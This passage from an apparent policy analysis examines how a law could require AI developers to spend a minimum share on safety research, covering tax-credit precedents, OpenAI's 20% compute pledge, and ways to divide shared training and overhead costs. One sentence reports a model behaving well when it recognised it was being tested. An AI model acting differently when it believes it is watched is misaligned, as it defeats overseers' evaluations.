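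The tax form also suits AI poorly because it has no line for chips that a company owns. The statute doesn't count depreciable property as supplies, and it counts the cost of rented computers only if they are off the company's premises and the company is neither their operator nor their primary user. A developer that rents an entire cluster for itself might therefore be unable to count the rent. Of the example developer's $150m of safety spending, $100m is compute, and much or all of that could be excluded.

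Another question on the form would be easier to adapt to a safety ratio. Companies must say whether they have included any new categories of expense, and if so, adjust the earlier years in the calculation to match. A developer that started counting RLHF as safety in 2028 would have to recalculate its 2027 figure with RLHF included. It could still reclassify the work, but nobody would mistake the change for growth in safety spending.

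A regulator could also rule on projects before they start, as some tax authorities do. With an advance ruling on a large disputed category such as RLHF, a developer would learn whether it was $100m short while it could still make up the shortfall. The regulator would be judging a plan, so an auditor would later have to check that the company had followed it. AI research changes direction quickly, and ruling on each experiment would be too slow. Rulings on types of work, with examples like the Treasury's, seem more practical.

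### A proposed tax credit for AI security research

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a separate tax credit for AI safety and security. Axios reported that the group would lobby Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI regulation, to include the credit in that year's budget bill. Unlike a required minimum share of spending, the credit would be voluntary.

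Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for qualifying work. To receive it, a developer would have to spend more on such work than the year before, publish the findings with any redactions security required, and maintain a public policy for managing risks as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years. The Treasury and the IRS would administer it, and could consult other agencies about definitions.

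The proposal's list of qualifying research covers eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, transparency, bias, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". A developer could plausibly put RLHF under alignment and much of its ordinary product design under collaboration. The proposal has no equivalent of tax law's four-part test to narrow these areas, although the agencies could add one.

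It is also unclear how much the credit would be worth. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1bn of income and $40m of qualifying research. The 25% comes to $10m, which the developer can treat as exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that would save it $2.1m, whereas an ordinary $10m tax credit would save it the full $10m. A loss-making developer would get nothing from either version that year unless it could claim a refund or sell the credit, which Haykel suggests as possibilities.

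The growth condition would work differently from the one in section 41. As Haykel describes it, the 25% credit applies to all of a developer's qualifying spending once the total exceeds the previous year's. A developer whose spending rose from $39m to $40m would get credit on the whole $40m, while one whose spending fell from $41m to $40m would get none. This would encourage developers to increase spending slightly every year, and a developer that doubled its safety research for one urgent project could lose the credit the year after.

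But growth conditions do discourage exaggeration. Under the section 41 formula described earlier, a company that claims an extra $1 gains 14 cents now and loses about 7 cents over the next three years, because the claim raises its average. Under the AI proposal, each dollar of relabelled work would raise the next year's threshold by a dollar. A fixed minimum share has no such effect, so a developer that labelled $100m of capability work as safety this year could do the same next year.

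## Choosing the total and the unit of measurement

A research tax credit depends only on how much a company spends on research, but a safety ratio also depends on the total that safety spending is divided by. A company that can't get an auditor to count more of its work as safety can still raise its ratio by shrinking the total or by choosing a unit of measurement that gives a higher result.

### Four possible totals

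Suppose a regulator uses the earlier definition that counts half of evaluation spending as safety spending. The example developer's safety spending is then $115m, of which $75m is for compute and $40m is for staff. Serving customers costs a further $1,000m.

| What the total includes | Safety ($m) | Total ($m) | Safety share | 25% of the total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research spending | 115 | 1,000 | 11.5% | 250 |
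| Research and serving customers | 115 | 2,000 | 5.75% | 500 |
| Research compute only | 75 | 700 | 10.7% | 175 |
| Research spending, after $200m of capability work moves to an affiliate outside the rule | 115 | 800 | 14.4% | 200 |

Research spending is the natural total for a law about how companies divide their research, but it gives them a reason to book research as something else. Work on making a model cheaper to run could be classed as either research or part of serving customers. If the developer moved $100m of such work out of its research budget, its safety share would rise to 12.8%. The share would rise by the same amount if the developer actually moved $100m of chips from capability work to serving customers, so an auditor would have to find out which had happened.

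Including serving customers in the total, as SB 27's three compute categories do, removes that problem but makes the required safety spending rise with sales. With a 25% minimum, every extra dollar spent on serving customers requires another 33 cents of safety spending. This could be defended because a widely used model can do more harm. However, the developer could also move chips from serving customers to capability research without changing its safety share. AI Futures Project suggests a separate 70% minimum for serving customers, which would limit such moves.

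A total of research compute excludes staff, so it gives developers a reason to run large experiments rather than hire. Safety work accounts for 20% of the example developer's staff spending, but none of that would help it comply. The 10.7% in the table is close to the 11.5% only because the research budget includes $100m of shared costs, none of which the developer has assigned to safety.

Revenue is probably the easiest total to check, since financial auditors already examine it. But a developer that did years of research before selling anything would not have to spend anything on safety during those years. Revenue can also grow faster than a company can sensibly hire researchers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives the company's revenue as $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 and $17.0bn in the third, so a minimum tied to revenue would have more than tripled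 in six months.

A law that sets a ratio needs to define "total spending". Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that most of the company's $104.0bn net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting effect. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed to investors who held convertible notes and similar contracts. Accounting rules treat that $94.3bn increase as a loss, although the company paid no cash. Its operating costs were about $34.5bn. A hypothetical $3bn of safety spending would have been 8.7% of operating costs, but only 2.3% of a total that also included the $94.3bn. The law should therefore define total spending as operating costs and specify how to treat other non-cash items, such as the $2bn charge that Anthropic recorded in the third quarter for matching employees' charitable donations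 with shares.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a total that would stay the same however much the company grew. "Secured" might cover only chips already running, or also chips OpenAI had ordered.

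The schedule was also unclear. One person familiar with the team said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the compute at the end (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, *Fortune*).

These readings differ greatly for a growing company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year, and its compute then doubled annually, totaling 1,500 units over four years.

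| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

Doubling may be too cautious an assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of compute, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

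Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team had received far less than 20% of even the July 2023 amount. It had a share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and could ask for extra chips between reviews. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said executives routinely refused those requests. By the time of the report, OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*.

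The sources were anonymous and the article cites no compute records, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". This is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as worded, because the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement said that "many teams" would contribute.

OpenAI later relied on a broad reading of its promise. In *Letter to OpenAI*, Senator Brian Schatz's office asked whether the company would honour the 20% and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to AI safety. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, and that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across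 the company rather than one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated this in a social media post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. He left out the words "secured to date", which made the total sound larger than it was.

The numerator had also broadened. The 2023 announcement promised compute for aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the 20% could go to any safety effort, that existing work might count, and OpenAI could have met much of its pledge with compute it was already using. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

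A law could avoid most of this by using the current year's total. Last year's total would be easier to plan around, but it has a milder version of the same problem. If a company's compute triples, 25% of last year's total is only about 8% of this year's.

### Money, chip-hours and arithmetic operations

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. It is easy to count, but it treats all chips as equal. Nvidia lists a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a chip from 2022, and about 2,250 trillion for the newer B200, both in a common 16-bit number format.

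Suppose a developer gives its safety teams 25,000 H100s and keeps 75,000 B200s for everything else, with all the chips equally busy. Safety then gets 25% of the chip-hours but only 12.8% of the arithmetic capacity. If the legal minimum were set in chip-hours, a developer could therefore comply by passing its old chips to the safety teams whenever it bought new ones.

Counting operations would stop that, but a team could report up to double the compute by switching to an 8-bit format, in which both chips can do about twice as many operations per second. Peak figures are also only upper limits. When a model generates text, its chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, whereas a well-run training job keeps them busier. Evaluations involve a lot of text generation, so counting the operations actually performed would understate how much of the company's hardware evaluations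 occupy.

A better unit for a compute ratio might be a weighted chip-hour, in which an hour on a B200 counts as 2.3 hours on an H100. Oil and gas reporting is a loose precedent. Strauss and O'Reilly note that US producers must report their average cost per barrel of oil or its equivalent in gas, using common definitions. A regulator would have to publish the weights and update them for new chips, including those that Google and Amazon design. The weights would be imperfect because a chip that is good for training may be less good for other work, but every company would use the same ones.

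A ratio measured in money can count both staff and chips, and it reflects what the company gives up. But the cost of a chip-hour depends on how the company prices it.

### What an hour of compute costs

When one department of a company charges another for using its chips, the charge is called a transfer price. Management can set it more or less as it likes, since no money leaves the company. If the example developer charged its safety teams twice what the chips cost, on the grounds that outside customers would pay that much, their $75m of compute would become $150m. The developer's safety share would rise from 11.5% to 17.7% with no extra chips. Donations of compute to outside safety groups, which AI Futures Project would count towards the minimum, could likewise be valued at cost or at list price.

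A rule charging everyone at cost would help, but a company can pay different prices for the same type of chip. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic spent $5bn on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Suppose half of a developer's chip-hours cost $2 each and the other half cost $4, and safety teams use 10% of the total. Safety's share of the cost is 6.7% if those teams get the cheaper chip-hours and 13.3% if they get the more expensive ones. Charging every team the company's average price for that type of chip gives 10%, which seems much fairer.

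The price also has to account for idle chips. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that pays for leased planes whether or not it fills the seats. A developer with spare capacity could reserve it for safety and report the full cost, even if the safety teams hardly used it. Counting only chips in use would prevent this, though a company could still run pointless jobs on idle chips so that they count.

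Comparisons are also harder when some chips are rented and others are owned. The price of a rented chip normally includes electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit, while a company that owns its chips records most of these separately or not at all. If the safety teams used rented chips and the capability teams used owned ones, the safety share could look too high. Developers' arrangements are also changing. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, but it now has $161bn of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, a chip company. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

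When a company buys chips, it usually spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation. A law could use the same method or count the full cost in the year of purchase. Suppose the example developer buys $200m of chips for its safety teams, expects them to last five years, and changes nothing else.

| Method | Safety share in the first year | Safety share in the second year |
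|---|---|---|
| Count the purchase price | 26.25% | 11.5% |
| Count depreciation of $40m a year | 14.9% | 14.9% |

If the law counted the purchase price, the developer would meet the ratio in the first year and could then move the chips to capability work. Counting depreciation is therefore safer, but it depends on the company's estimate of how long chips last. Chips also have no depreciation cost once the company has written them off, so giving old chips to the safety teams might add many chip-hours but almost no spending.

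### Affiliates, parent companies and cloud partners

The example developer raised its share to 14.4% by moving $200m of capability work to an affiliate, though the work and the people doing it could be the same as before. The US research tax credit limits this by treating companies under common control as one taxpayer, with control generally meaning ownership of more than 50%. A safety law could copy this rule, but a developer might then hold exactly half of a joint venture and have an agreement to use whatever models it built. It would be better for the total to include any capability work whose results the developer has a right to use, whoever owns the company that does it.

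In a large technology group, the ratio depends on whether the total covers the whole group or only its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* offers a first guess that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory each use about half of their parent company's AI compute. The rest goes to uses such as Google's cloud customers and the systems that recommend posts and videos. If Google DeepMind devoted 20% of its compute to safety, that would be only about 10% of Google's AI compute. Using the whole group as the total would penalise Google for having other businesses, while using the laboratory alone would let Google shrink the total by moving model development to another division. The total should probably include the development of general-purpose models wherever in the group it happens.

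When a developer sells through cloud companies, it can be unclear whose total should include the compute. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude to their own customers. If a cloud company supplies the chips for such sales, the developer could argue that those chips belong in the cloud company's total. If 40% of the example developer's $1,000m of service to customers ran this way, leaving it out would raise the safety share from 5.75% to 7.2%. But a developer that also had to devote 70% of its compute to customers would want to include the same chips, so a law with both minimums should require developers to count the chips the same way for each.

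Some AI companies also rent chips to each other. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The simplest rule would be that whoever decides what runs on a chip reports it.

A supplier that is also an investor can affect the total through its prices. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025 in which close to half of $34bn in costs went to Microsoft, a major shareholder. Such a supplier could offer cheap chips in return for a larger share of revenue, which would lower the developer's recorded research spending without reducing the amount of research. An auditor would need to read the contracts to detect this. Strauss and O'Reilly complained in early November 2026 that Anthropic had not filed its computing contracts with its cloud partners or disclosed how much it pays each one.

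### The reporting period

With an annual minimum, a company could spend nine months on capability work and do nearly all its safety research in the last three. It would comply, but its safety teams would have had almost no chips while it was training its most capable model. A strict monthly minimum could get in the way of large training runs, which may need most of a company's chips for weeks. An annual minimum combined with a lower monthly one would leave room for these runs and keep some safety research going all year.

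The choice of reporting period matters more when spending is growing fast. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. If safety had accounted for 25% of that expense in the first quarter and safety spending had stayed the same in dollars, its share would have fallen to 8.6% by the third quarter but been 13.5% over the nine months as a whole. A company would want to report whichever period looked best, so the law should require the same dates every year.

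### What outsiders can see

Public data can give a rough idea of some totals but not of safety spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development compute in 2024. About $500m of that went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch took the overall spending from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself, so the split is approximate.

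Safety research could be a large or a tiny part of the other $4.5bn. But the estimate shows that the cost of training released models would be a very poor total for a ratio, because safety compute of $125m would equal 25% of that cost but only 2.5% of research compute.

Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports about the company's projections and couldn't separate out staff costs.

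Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has added much better financial data. It appeared in October, and the company had amended it three times by 17 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year, and Sacra gives $9.863bn for the third quarter alone. Sacra notes that this expense covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used as the cost of either serving customers or research. Sacra's breakdown of the accounts has no figure for safety research.

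US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require more detail so that investors can judge whether the chips will earn a return. They point out that Anthropic doesn't report how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. An outsider trying to calculate safety's share of compute would therefore lack both the amount used for safety and the total.

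## Dividing the cost of shared compute and training runs

Suppose $200m of the example developer's $480m of capability compute pays for one large training run. The product teams sell the model, and the safety teams also use it to look for deception and study how the model works. The company books the whole run as capability work, so its safety share is 11.5%, with half of its evaluations counted as safety work. Its head of safety might object that the safety teams would otherwise have had to train their own model, for perhaps $40m.

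A shared training run is a joint cost, meaning the cost of one thing that several activities use at once. The company can't divide it by counting chip-hours, because every chip-hour went into the same model, and the safety teams' use of that model doesn't leave less of it for other teams. The company has to start by estimating what it would have spent if some of the teams hadn't existed.

| Teams that need a model | Cheapest way to supply them | Cost ($m) |
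|---|---|---|
| Safety only | A smaller model | 40 |
| Product only | The large model | 200 |
| Both | The large model | 200 |

The safety teams add nothing to the bill if the company already has the product model, while the product teams add $160m if it already has the safety model. Charging each side only what it adds leaves $40m unallocated. Charging each side what it would have spent alone brings in $240m, $40m more than the company spent. Either side would have needed to spend that $40m, and the accounts cannot show which of them caused it.

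### Five possible charges

An activity's incremental cost is the amount it adds to the company's total cost. Its stand-alone cost is what it would cost if the company did nothing else. *Controlling Cross-Subsidy Between Regulated and Competitive Services* (1987), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the Department of Justice's definition of a fair range. A division of shared costs is free of subsidy if every service, and every possible group of services, pays at least its incremental cost and at most its stand-alone cost. Under this definition, the safety teams' share could be anything from zero to $40m.

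| Method | Calculation | Charge to safety ($m) | Safety spending ($m) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 200 − 200 | 0 | 115 | 11.5% |
| Shapley value | (40 + 0) ÷ 2 | 20 | 135 | 13.5% |
| In proportion to stand-alone costs | 200 × 40 ÷ (40 + 200) | 33.3 | 148.3 | 14.8% |
| Stand-alone cost | 40 | 40 | 155 | 15.5% |
| The whole run | 200 | 200 | 315 | 31.5% |

The total stays at $1,000m under every method because it already includes the training run. The first four methods fall within the Department of Justice's range but leave the company far below the 25% minimum, and only the last lets it meet the minimum. A rule that no charge may exceed stand-alone cost would therefore matter more than the choice among the first four.

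The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, charges each team the average of what it would add to the bill across every order in which the teams could join. If safety joins first, it adds $40m and product adds the remaining $160m. If product joins first, it adds $200m and safety adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives $20m for safety and $180m for product. Dividing the run into two layers gives the same answer. Both teams need the first $40m, so they split it equally, and only product needs the other $160m, so product pays all of it.

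Shapley proved that just one method meets all of these conditions:

- The charges add up to the total cost.
- Two users who would add the same amount in every situation pay the same.
- A user who never adds anything pays nothing.
- Dividing two costs separately and adding up the charges gives the same result as dividing the combined cost.

The third condition doesn't exempt the safety teams, because they would add $40m if they came first. Anyone who wants to charge them nothing has to argue that the order isn't arbitrary, because the company was always going to train the product model. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the second condition, since safety would pay nothing even if it needed the same $200m model as product.

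The fourth condition stops a company from changing how much it charges to safety by reporting the same spending differently. Proportional division fails this condition. If the company reported the run as two projects, one costing $40m that both safety and product work needed and one costing $160m that only product work needed, safety's proportional charge would fall from $33.3m to $20m.

Even the Shapley value depends on who counts as a separate user. If the company listed interpretability and alignment separately, and each needed the same $40m model, three users would split the cost of the first layer and the two safety teams would together pay $26.7m. Under proportional division they would pay $57.1m, more than the $40m cost of one model for both. The Department of Justice's definition covers groups as well as single services, so it would rule out the $57.1m charge. A safety law could avoid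 the problem by treating all safety work as one user and everything else as another.

### Whether safety research needs the expensive model

The best argument for incremental cost is that it measures what the company gave up for safety. In this case the company gave up nothing, just as Union Carbide's experiments added nothing to its bill for ordinary raw materials. If the company lengthened the run for a safety experiment, or saved extra copies of the half-trained model for its researchers, those costs would count. An auditor can at least look for such changes, but has no invoice to check for the $40m model.

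A zero charge, like the Union Carbide rule, rewards a company for training a separate model. If the safety teams got their own $40m model, the share would rise to 14.9%, even after adding the $40m to the total. A regulator could refuse to count the extra model unless the teams showed why the existing one was inadequate.

The argument for a fuller charge is that safety research often needs the most capable models, so a company that lets its researchers use them is providing something valuable. For example, researchers with only a weaker model might never have found Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to behave well when it recognised a test. But Anthropic has also done useful safety research on smaller models, and some of the resulting fixes worked on larger ones, so the need for the most capable models seems to vary a lot between projects.

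That makes the $40m very uncertain, and three of the methods depend on it. If safety needed the full $200m model, its charge would be $100m under the Shapley value, for a share of 21.5%, and $200m under the stand-alone method, for a share of 31.5%. The company would need a stand-alone estimate of only $135m to reach the minimum, so its estimate would probably come out at about that figure. An auditor might reply that the researchers could have used another developer's freely available model, which would put the stand-alone cost close to zero.

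Even if safety work needs a model, a company that spends $115m on safety would be unlikely to spend another $200m on one just for that work. The hypothetical question also stops making sense for evaluations of a commercial model. The Department of Justice defined stand-alone cost as the cost of providing the same amount of a service without providing any other. A telephone company could carry local calls without selling anything else, but without the commercial product there would be no model to evaluate.

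Incremental cost therefore seems the better default. If regulators worry that safety teams will end up with weak models, they can directly require companies to give those teams access to strong ones. If a zero charge makes the minimum too hard to reach, regulators can lower the required percentage, which is simpler than estimating the price of a hypothetical model for every run. However, a lower percentage would also help companies whose safety teams never use the large models.

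Any positive charge would also need a limit over time. A model can stay in use for several years, and a company that charged its safety teams $40m each year would count the same model repeatedly.

### Telephone exchanges and gas pipelines

Regulators of telephone and energy companies have faced this problem for about a century. These companies used the same wires and pipes for services with regulated prices and for other services. Where regulated prices depended on costs, a company had a reason to assign as much of the shared cost as possible to the regulated services, much as an AI developer would have a reason to count it as safety spending.

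In 1923 Illinois cut the rates for coin-box telephones in Chicago. Illinois Bell sued, arguing that the new rates were so low they amounted to confiscation. Its Chicago equipment carried local calls and the first stretch of calls to other states. Because dividing the equipment was difficult, the company charged everything between the customer's telephone and the long-distance switchboard to service within the state. The US Supreme Court rejected this in *Smith v. Illinois Bell Tel. Co.* (1930). It accepted that "extreme nicety is not required", but held that the company could not ignore how the equipment was actually used. It sent the case back to the lower court to find "some practical method" of dividing it.

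According to the company, only 0.5% of calls from Chicago subscribers became interstate toll calls. The Court did not accept that figure as decisive, because time and labour also affected how heavily each service used the equipment. The equivalent shortcut for a training run would be to count queries. If safety teams sent 5% of the queries the model answered, they would pay $10m. But a researcher who spends six months studying a model's internals may send it very few queries.

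*Smith* looks like a partial precedent against allocating none of a shared cost to safety. The Court insisted on a division mainly because the state and federal governments each had authority over different calls, and neither could set fair rates without knowing the costs on its own side. A safety ratio may have only one regulator, so this reason may not apply. The Court also did not require much precision. In a footnote, it cited an earlier case in which it had found it sufficient to credit Houston's local exchange with a flat 25% of the long-distance revenue from calls that began there.

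The gas case is closer to a training run. A pipeline from Texas to Denver supplied local customers in Texas, factories in Colorado, and distributors who resold the gas. The Federal Power Commission could regulate only the interstate wholesale prices, so it had to decide how much of the pipeline's cost to assign to wholesale customers. It divided some costs according to each customer's gas use over the year, and others according to use on the system's busiest day, 9 February 1939. It allocated half of the owners' return on the pipeline by each method.

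The company wanted to divide the entire return by use on the busiest day, when the factories might be taking little gas. In *Colorado Interstate Gas Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1945), the US Supreme Court upheld the commission's half-and-half split because the company's method would have given the factories partly free transport. It wrote that "allocation of costs is not a matter for the slide-rule". The commission's split supported a cut of about $2.1m a year in the company's wholesale charges, out of $4.4m.

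The company also complained that the factories were paying for pipe north of Pueblo that their gas never entered. The Court rejected this complaint because the commission had found that nobody would have built the pipeline without both the industrial market in Pueblo and the wholesale market in Denver. That finding is probably the most useful fact in the case for an AI regulator, because the example developer would have trained its model even if it had no safety teams. The Court's reason for making everyone share the cost of the whole line therefore doesn't apply to the developer.

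Oil and gas from the same well are an even clearer example of joint products, since a company can hardly extract one without the other. In the Permian Basin rate cases of the 1960s, according to Justia's summary, the Federal Power Commission had difficulty computing the cost of gas produced with oil, but found that it was lower than the cost of gas from existing gas-only wells. An AI regulator could similarly cap the charge at the price of a comparable smaller model, without deciding the exact amount below that cap.

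### The FCC's rules and what became of them

By the 1980s American telephone companies wanted to sell voice mail and data services over the same network as ordinary calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required them to put such services in separate subsidiaries. In 1986 it decided that this was wasteful, and it replaced the requirement with accounting rules. The FCC's Part 64 rules (2020 edition) set out an order of preference:

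1. Charge a cost directly to regulated or unregulated work wherever possible.
2. Group the remaining costs into similar categories and divide each by analysing where it comes from.
3. If that doesn't work, divide it in line with a related cost that the company has already divided.
4. If there is no related cost, use the ratio of all the expenses that the company has already assigned to each side.

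If a regulator found no better basis for dividing the $200m run, the last step would charge $32.9m of it to safety. Apart from the run and the $100m of shared costs, the example developer spends $700m, of which $115m, or 16.4%, is for safety. The result is very close to proportional division, but every extra dollar that the company labels as safety would also move 29 cents of the training run's cost into the safety total.

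The rules didn't end the arguments. GAO called the process "unavoidably subjective" and thought the FCC would have to keep making its own judgments. In one dispute over cost allocations, a court sent three issues back to the FCC in 1988, and the agency took nearly nine years to resolve them. According to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the FCC then reversed itself on two of the three because the telephone companies hadn't justified their figures.

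The FCC faced a similar problem with payphones when it had to set a price for calls made without coins. It first chose $0.35, the usual price of a local coin call, on the grounds that the two kinds of call cost about the same. The D.C. Circuit (2000) recounts that it sent this price back because the FCC had ignored evidence that the costs differed. On its third attempt, in 1999, the FCC added up the costs of a coinless call, including a share of the monthly cost of the telephone itself. FindLaw's copy of the court's decision gives the new price as $0.24, almost a third lower.

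Checking the allocations was harder than writing the rules. GAO's *FCC's Oversight Efforts to Control Cross-Subsidization* (1993) found that the FCC had 14 auditors for 297 areas of the companies' accounts, enough to reach each area about once every 18 years, but couldn't impose a penalty more than five years after a misallocation. The companies hired accounting firms to audit their allocations every year, but FCC visits uncovered over $300m of misallocated costs that those audits had missed. FCC staff reviewed 17 audits from 1990 and found at least one problem in 15 of them.

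The FCC eventually mostly stopped needing to know how shared costs were divided. From 1991 it capped many companies' prices directly, so moving a cost to the regulated side no longer justified a higher price. *Petition of AT&T Inc. For Forbearance Under 47 U.S.C. § 160* (FCC, 2008) released AT&T from the allocation rules, on condition that it supply accounting data on request. Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell* (McDowell, 2008), by a member of the majority, described the rules as belonging to the regulation "of yesteryear". Later that year the FCC gave Verizon and Qwest the same relief.

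The FCC has since repealed some related reporting requirements, effective 15 June 2026. California's utility regulator objected that the reports helped it see how companies divided their costs. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026) replied that nobody had filed the reports for nearly two decades and that states could demand the data themselves.

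A safety ratio can't avoid the problem of dividing shared costs the way a price cap can, because it regulates reported costs. The closest equivalent to a price cap would be a requirement that doesn't depend on dividing anything, such as a guaranteed number of chip-hours for safety teams on the company's best model. Telephone regulation also had opposing parties with money at stake, which a safety ratio may lack. The city of Chicago fought Illinois Bell for years over its residents' bills, but nobody's bill goes up when an AI developer charges its safety teams too much for a training run.

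### Idle and reserved chips

Ordinary chip time is easier to divide than a training run, because two jobs can't both use all of the same chip-hour. The difficulty is how to divide idle time. Suppose a cluster costs $100m a year. Safety jobs use 15% of its chip-hours, capability jobs use 60%, and 25% are idle.

| Treatment of idle time | Charge to safety ($m) |
|---|---|
| Count only the hours that safety jobs used | 15 |
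| Spread idle time in proportion to use | 20 |
| Charge all idle time to safety, as a reserve for its future work | 40 |

Spreading the idle time is reasonable if it comes from repairs and gaps between jobs, which affect everyone. Counting only the hours safety work used is stricter than it looks, because the ratio's total still includes the full $100m. If the law also excluded idle time from the total, safety's share of the cluster would be 20%, the same as with spreading.

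Much idle time has a more specific cause, though. A developer may buy chips early for a large training run next year, and those chips are a capability expense even while they sit unused. The FCC faced a similar problem with telephone switches and cables. It made companies forecast three years of use and split the cost using the year in which unregulated services' share of use would be highest. Ordinary callers therefore didn't have to pay for capacity built for a company's new businesses.

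Copying this rule exactly would be too strict. If safety teams used 40% of a cluster this year and the company expected that to fall to 10% in two years, the rule would give only 10% credit from the start, even though the research is happening now. A fairer rule would count the hours that safety jobs use and apply the forecast only to idle time. With the same 10% forecast, the company would get $15m of credit for use of the cluster in the table and $2.5m for its idle time, or $17.5m in all.

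There is a reasonable argument for a lower charge, because a developer buys a cluster big enough for its largest run, and safety jobs that use the idle capacity don't need one that size. Suppose that safety accounts for 20% of the hours used over the year but only 4% in the busiest week. The gas commission's half-and-half method would charge it 12%, or $12m. Wholesale gas had priority over the factories' gas, and the company had cut off or reduced the factories' supply about 15 times in 12 years. The commission counted only the interruptions that happened in the year it was studying. On the same principle, a safety team whose jobs can be interrupted for a product launch should get credit for the hours it receives, whatever the company promised.

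Chips that a safety team has reserved but isn't using are harder to account for, because the company gives something up only if capability teams are waiting for them. A regulator could count these idle hours only when other jobs were queuing and couldn't take the chips, perhaps up to a limit of 10% of the hours that the safety team used. Without a limit, a company could meet its minimum by reserving chips for safety work and leaving them idle.

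### Failed runs

A failed safety experiment would count in full under a purpose test, but the cost of a failed attempt at a shared model is harder to allocate. Suppose the developer spent $50m on a first attempt, abandoned it, and then trained the $200m model successfully. The joint cost is arguably $250m. If a $40m model would have worked first time, its stand-alone cost is still $40m and the Shapley charge $20m. If it would also have needed a failed attempt, costing proportionally as much, its stand-alone cost is $50m and the charge is $25m. The incremental cost is zero in both cases.

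The amount of work lost in a failed attempt also varies. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so after a hardware fault they can usually resume from the last copy and lose only the work done since. A company that reported the entire run as a failure and also counted it as part of the finished model would be counting most of it twice.

The same question matters more for smaller trial runs, because final training runs can be a small part of research compute, as they were at OpenAI in 2024. Besides its large run, the example developer spends $280m on capability compute. If all of that were part of the joint cost, and a smaller model would have needed proportionate spending on experiments, the stand-alone cost would rise from $40m to $96m. The Shapley charge would then be $48m and the safety share 16.3%. Deciding where the run begins could therefore change the ratio more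 than choosing between the Shapley value and stand-alone cost.

A company short of its minimum would also be tempted to reclassify failed capability runs. A model that became unstable halfway through training has little commercial value, but safety researchers might learn something from it, so the company could give it to them and report the run's $50m cost as safety spending. The company spent that money trying to build a product, so only the cost of studying the failed model should count.

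## Dividing staff time and overheads

The example developer has $100m of shared costs for buildings, management and security. The US government reimburses many contractors for their costs, so it has detailed rules for dividing overheads like these between its contracts and a contractor's other work.

### Benefit and cause

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's rulebook for buying things. Under section 31.201-4, in the codified wording of *Subpart 31.2*, a company can charge a cost to an activity on the basis of "relative benefits received or other equitable relationship". Subject to that condition, a cost belongs to a government contract if it meets any one of three tests:

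- the company incurred it specifically for the contract;
- it benefits both the contract and other work, and the company can divide it in reasonable proportion to the benefits;
- the business needs it to operate, even though nobody can trace it to particular work.

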